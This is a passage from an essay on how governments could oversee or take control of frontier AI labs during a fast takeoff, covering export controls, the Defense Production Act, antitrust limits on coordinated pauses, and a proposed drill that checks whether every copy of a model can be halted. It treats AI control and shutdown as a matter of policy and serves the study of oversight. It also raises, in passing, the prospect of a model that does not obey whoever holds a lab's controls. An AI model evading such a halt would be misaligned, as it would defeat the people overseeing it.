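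The order also didn't bar American staff from using the models. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of them foreign nationals. An order like this would slow the lab down badly if people do most of the research, but if 100,000 copies of a model do most of it, the lab could carry on with its 700 American researchers supervising. Export controls on access would slow a lab much less as research became automated, unless officials also restricted what it could do with the copies.

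### Taking over a lab

The US government could steer a lab's work through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put orders for national defence ahead of other orders. It could use the Act to claim a lab's computing time, or to move the lab to the front of the queue for chips. Neither would transfer ownership of the lab. If officials tried to make the lab build something it had never sold, or remove safeguards it considered essential, the dispute would probably end up in court.

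Seizing a lab outright would be harder. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later, because Congress hadn't given him that power. A president who seized a lab without Congress's permission would face the same objection. Congress could allow it, but the government would normally have to compensate the owners, and Anthropic alone would cost about $1.5 trillion at its listing price.

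The steel case may be less reassuring during a fast takeoff. The government held the mills for most of those eight weeks, and when it gave them back they were much the same as before. If research were moving ten times as fast as usual, eight weeks controlling a leading lab would cover about a year and a half of ordinary progress. A court could return the buildings, but officials would still know what they had learned, and the court couldn't recover every copy of the model.

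Automation could also make a lab easier to take over, because researchers resigning in protest would matter much less. Whoever held the passwords could keep the models working, provided the models obeyed. That would make seizure more practical both for a government trying to stop a reckless company and for a president who wanted the lab's power for himself.

A government might prefer to help the lab that is ahead. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the June order and a national security memorandum signed four days later as more cautious than Trump's earlier policy, but says that faster adoption of advanced AI is still a stated aim of both. Officials who see a leading American lab as an advantage over China have reason to protect its lead.

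### Rules that might protect the leader

Critics say that leading labs ask for regulation because they can afford to comply and their competitors can't. Baker Botts reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, also a vice chair of the task force, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

Anthropic has asked for rules most openly. It endorsed SB 53 before the bill became law in 2025. In June 2026, while complying with the order against Fable 5, it said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear and fair legal process. When the controls ended, it called for strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, and Amodei later proposed legal limits on speed. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House Accord, which says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws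 or regulations".

These rules have size thresholds, which is a good answer to the claim that they would crush small firms. A start-up that earns $5 million a year, for example, is exempt from SB 53's main duties. But a leading lab's most dangerous competitor is rarely a small firm. If audits and reports cost every covered company $20 million a year, that would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and about 0.025% for one earning $81 billion. The burden would fall most heavily on companies that had just grown large enough to become serious rivals.

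A technical standard could do more to protect the leader than paperwork does. After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common way to score how serious a bypass is, together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed four criteria:

- how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack
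- how easily other people could find it

These are sensible questions, and Anthropic had just experienced the consequences of having no agreed answers. It has also invited other developers to join. But the companies writing the first draft are among the richest in the industry, and Anthropic doubled its safeguards staff in the month before Fable 5's launch. If that effort became the legal minimum, a trailing lab might have to move half its engineers to meet it. Developers that publish their weights would struggle even more, since they can't add a new filter to copies that people have already downloaded.

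A rule that slowed AI development could protect the leader's position or erode it, depending on what the rule limited. If governments capped how capable any model could be, the leader would have to wait at the cap while its rivals caught up. If they capped the share of computing power that each lab could spend on research, every lab would slow down, but the leader would probably stay ahead. A lab that sincerely wanted a slower race could support either rule, so a lab that supported only the second would deserve more suspicion.

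Even a self-interested lab can be right about the danger. Legislators can address the risk of regulatory capture by having people with no stake in the labs write the standard and having the government pay for audits at companies near the threshold.

### When rivals want to slow down together

Competition law can stop labs from agreeing not to develop better models, which many safety researchers want them to do. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, bars companies from conspiring to restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they normally condemn some kinds, including agreements to restrict output, without considering the reasons for them. Labs that agreed to stop developing better models could be accused of restricting output.

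*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies this to four versions of a pause that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. In each version, labs would stop certain work if tests found that a model had dangerous abilities.

| Kind of pause | How it works | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
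| By contract | The labs promise each other to pause if any of their models fails | Considerable, and a court might refuse to weigh the benefits |
| Through a shared auditor | Each lab promises the same auditor to pause when it reports a failure at any lab | Significant, though the auditor's independence might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
| Required by law | All the labs pause because they have to | None |

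On this analysis, OpenAI's old pledge to stop competing with a safer rival and "start assisting" it would have carried less legal risk if OpenAI had promised only to stop competing. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it would need the other project's consent to assist it, and a court could treat that arrangement as an agreement between competitors to restrict output.

The legal risk is hard to remove because so many people can sue. Even if the Justice Department and the FTC promised not to take action against the labs, a state attorney general or a customer could still sue. A lab that didn't want to pause could also use the law as an excuse by saying its lawyers had forbidden it, which outsiders would find hard to disprove.

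But competition law allows more cooperation than labs sometimes suggest. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, so some cooperation is possible. Rivals can also hold each other to a safe pace without making a deal, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat such tacit coordination as a violation by itself. The labs would face more legal risk if they exchanged confidential figures on computing power to check that everyone was keeping to the pace, because sharing sensitive information can also break the law.

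The White House Accord comes close to what competition law forbids, since its signatories will meet regularly to set standards. Gan argues that setting safety standards is different from agreeing on prices or output, but doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. A law requiring every lab to slow down would avoid this problem, but it would bind only labs within reach of the government that passed it. That is why some people want an agreement between the United States and China.

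### Could a state act within months?

The US government ordered the suspension of Fable 5 three days after its release, and Anthropic complied within a few hours. Most official processes are much slower. The White House Accord's deadline for minimum standards is four months after its signing, and the task force has about as long to write its report.

In Gan's 18-month race, half of the models' progress and about three-quarters of the danger come in roughly the last three months. A government that noticed the takeoff at the start of those months could still send a letter like the one Anthropic received, but it would have no time for another task force. Under SB 53, it might get one more summary from the lab before the race ended.

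A state could probably act fast enough against a lab if it knew how far ahead the lab was, but it might well not find out in time. It would also have to be willing to act. CBS News cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, while Trump has resisted calls to slow it down. A president who opposes slowing AI down might leave the lab alone even after an inspector had explained the situation.

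To check whether they find out about new models in time to act, officials could compare the day a lab first used each model for research with the day a government expert first tested it. Suppose a lab used a model internally for four months before release. If experts got it in the first week, they would have most of that period to act, but if they got it 30 days before release, the lab would already have had three months to build the next model. Embedded evaluators could record both dates.

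Governments could also hold a drill. Officials would order a lab, without warning, to stop one internal model from doing any research for 48 hours, and outside experts would check whether every copy had stopped. If stopping them all took six hours, an emergency order might work during a takeoff. If it took three weeks, or if nobody could say how many copies were running, the government would know that its legal power was much weaker than it seemed.
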